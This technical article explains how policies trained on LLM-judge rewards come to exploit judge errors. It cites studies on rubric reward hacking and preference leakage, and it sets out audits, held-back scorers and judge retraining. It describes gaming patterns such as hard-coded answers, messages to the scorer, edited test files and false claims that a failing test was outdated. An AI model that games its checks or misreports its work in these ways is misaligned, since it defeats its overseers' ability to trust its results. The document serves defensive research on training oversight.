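| | 7B judge (Qwen2.5) | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
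| | Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

During training, the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted many more of the smaller policy's answers, but fewer of the answers were correct. The score alone would have looked like steady progress, as a critic's overestimates can.

On a larger set of 500 problems, training with the correct reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of improvement under the judges probably comes from their errors. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). It might not have improved within 150 steps under any reward, so its lack of improvement under the judges is not evidence against them. Its fall to 25% is better evidence, since its accuracy with the correct reward ended at 32%.

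The 3-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on the smaller policy's training answers rose from 27% to an average of 86% over the last 50 of those steps. Wang had set the threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. If it still accepted about 80% of correct answers by then, it was no longer distinguishing them from wrong ones.

The wrong answers looked ordinary. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A program that searches for odd text would miss such an answer. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end, but three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families still differed widely.

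In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge considered satisfied. The weak judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field.

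Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Random changes in a judge's verdicts would also cause some criteria to be newly marked as satisfied by mistake, so the rise is more informative than the level. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel can make mistakes too, but a separate medical benchmark showed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

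The false credits fell into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related but different claim. For the date parser, an error of the first kind would be accepting a fix that handles written months but breaks another format mentioned in the request. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A team can therefore look for these errors before training and expect the same kinds later.

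### Auditing the accepted attempts

An audit should start with the attempts that the judge accepted, since the policy will imitate them. The team should sample ordinary and hard tasks separately, as in the first check of the log. If the 12 accepted cases of gaming are all on hard tasks, a sample of 100 from the 164 accepted hard attempts would contain about seven of them, while a sample of 100 from all accepted attempts would contain about one.

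The team then measures the judge's errors for each pattern of failure, which also requires checking rejected attempts. Someone who reads only accepted attempts might find 12 cases of gaming but won't know whether the judge rejected another eight or another 800. A program can search the whole log for changed test files, but finding hard-coded answers, messages to the scorer and claims about tests that never ran mostly requires a reader or a model prompted to look for them.

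Twenty natural examples are too few to estimate the rate accurately. If the judge accepts 12 of them, its actual false-positive rate for gaming could be from about 39% to 78%. The team can produce more by adding the pattern to attempts that people have confirmed as failures. With 100 such cases, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

These examples should copy what the policy writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that the false-positive rate for one wording could differ from its pattern's average by up to 67 points. A judge that rejects a crude instruction to accept the work may still accept a polite claim that the failing test was out of date.

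A log can also be too small to show a kind of gaming that will matter later. If none of the 4,000 attempts contains a pattern, the policy that produced them could still use it in up to about 0.075% of attempts. That rate hardly matters for one round of imitation, but a later round of 100,000 attempts could contain about 75 examples. The team should therefore test the judge on kinds of gaming known from other projects, even if none appear in its own log.

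### Holding back an independent scorer

The team also needs a scorer that is not used to filter the data, label preferences or choose which version of the policy to keep, because each of these uses would select for the scorer's errors. Tests that the agent never sees are the best choice where they exist. Otherwise, the scorer is usually another language model. A judge related to the model that wrote the training data is a poor choice.

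*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a relationship biases a judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models' answers in pairs.

The researchers' leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons while Gemini prefers that student in only 40%, and the reverse holds for Gemini's student. The average win rate for each student is 50%, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with a 7-billion-parameter student, the actual score was 23.6%. It fell as the generator and the judge became less closely related:

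| Relationship of the generator to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias is not universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero (−0.1% with the same student). The score measures disagreement between judges, which is not always error. In a separate test with human preferences, however, GPT-4's mistakes favoured models trained on its own answers by 17.8 points, which supports the claim of error.

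These results come from chat benchmarks, not from agents' trajectories. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on programming and writing. A coding judge might be less biased than these figures suggest if it sees test results, but could be just as biased if it only reads the code.

The three judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so a judge cannot be relied on to check whether a related model wrote a text. The students had still picked up recognisable habits, because a small classifier identified which of the three had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. In the test with human preferences, a correction fitted on separate examples reduced the bias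 from 17.8 to 7.3 points, whereas a prompt intended to counter the bias did not help.

This bias could be mistaken for progress when an agent is trained on a teacher's trajectories. If Claude is both teacher and judge, the policy's attempts will resemble Claude's more closely after training, and the judge's scores may rise for that reason alone. An annotator that only chooses between recorded attempts may pass on less of its style. The leakage score was 5.2% when the generator supplied preferences for DPO and did not write the training answers.

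A judge from another family reduces this risk, but the two judges can still share errors, as with joint filters. The independent scorer should therefore also use different criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model before training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

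The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only about 9% was for errors or things to leave out. A coding rubric can have the same gap if it lists features to add but doesn't penalize unrelated changes. A second judge with the same rubric would also miss those changes, so the held-back judge should read the request and the final code without the rubric.

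### Comparing scores with outcomes after each round

After each round of training, the team should run the new policy on a fixed set of tasks, score its attempts with the training judge, and compare the scores with real outcomes. For example, suppose the judge accepted 16% of hard attempts in the first round and accepts 30% in the second. If its error rates haven't changed, the policy now succeeds on about a quarter of hard attempts. The team then checks 200 of the new attempts with tests and human readers:

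| | Attempts | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 16 | 13 |
| Failures | 184 | 47 |

The policy succeeds 8% of the time. The judge still accepts about 80% of successes, but its false-positive rate has doubled from 13% to 26%. Most of the apparent improvement comes from failures that the judge now accepts. The team should also count the patterns again to see whether the new false positives are gaming or convincing mistakes.

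Real outcomes should come from the state of the environment wherever possible. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes training on copies of websites, where a program checks success by querying the site's database. But in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) don't assume that rewards from such checks are safe from gaming.

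The comparison has to use the same sampling settings each time. In Wang's experiments, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose early in training even though the policies had hardly improved. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points on sampled answers, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely next word, and that smaller gain could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent. A team that compares varied attempts from the first round with more uniform ones from the second could mistake this consistency for new ability.

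Exposure also needs to be measured again, because it depends on the current policy. In three of Lyu, Zhao and Qin's six runs with only two patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by the end of training. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, but the policy initially produced it too rarely for it to become common first.

Where outcomes are expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers $y$ to a question $x$ with the rubric $C$ in its prompt. The researchers then compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric:

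$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

averaged over the words in each answer. The result is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With the weak judge, that peak came in the middle of training, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. The signal depends on the rubric being sound, so it could not have revealed that the answers were becoming too long and less accurate.

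### Retraining or replacing the scorer

If the judge's false-positive rate has risen, the team can retrain it on recent attempts with reliable labels. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early web-agent project, shows the value of matching a reward model's training data to the attempts it will score. The project trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on attempts by its own agent and some of the baseline agents, using the benchmark's programs to label them. The reward model correctly judged 79.4% of 100 hand-labelled attempts, compared with 70.5% to 73.3% for judges based on GPT-4.

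The source of the labels matters as much as the age of the attempts. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 12,500 recent attempts labeled by GPT-4.1. The small judge is cheaper to use than GPT-4.1, but it will tend to learn GPT-4.1's errors. If the policy has begun to exploit those errors, GPT-4.1 will label the exploits as successes in any new training data too.

Blocking a single pattern is rarely enough. When Lyu, Zhao and Qin blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited and repeated the run, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. When retraining a judge, the team should therefore include examples of every pattern the audit found and test the judge on held-out examples.

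Retraining the judge also doesn't remove the gaming that the policy has already learned. Suppose gaming has risen from 2% to 7% of hard attempts, and retraining cuts the judge's false-positive rate for it from 60% to 20%. Gamed attempts that the judge accepts would go from 1.2% to 1.4% of hard attempts, so about as much gaming would enter the next round's data as before. The team should rescore the old log with the new judge, remove the bad trajectories and train again from a version of the policy that was never trained on them.

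The alternative is to replace the scorer for the tasks where it fails. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to choose a suitable reward model for each task or write a program to check the answer. In online training on a mixture of tasks, one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 60.5% to 73.6% with these tailored rewards, but fell to 11.3% with a fixed general-purpose reward model. Accuracy also fell, to 42.4%, with hand-designed rewards that checked mathematics answers exactly, so errors in the reward model may not explain the whole fall to 11.3%.

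The agent in that system tests whether a new program runs and whether a reward model matches its documentation. Neither check measures how often the new scorer accepts a failure. The new scorer should go through the same pattern tests as the judge it replaces, including the examples of gaming that fooled that judge, before it filters any training data.
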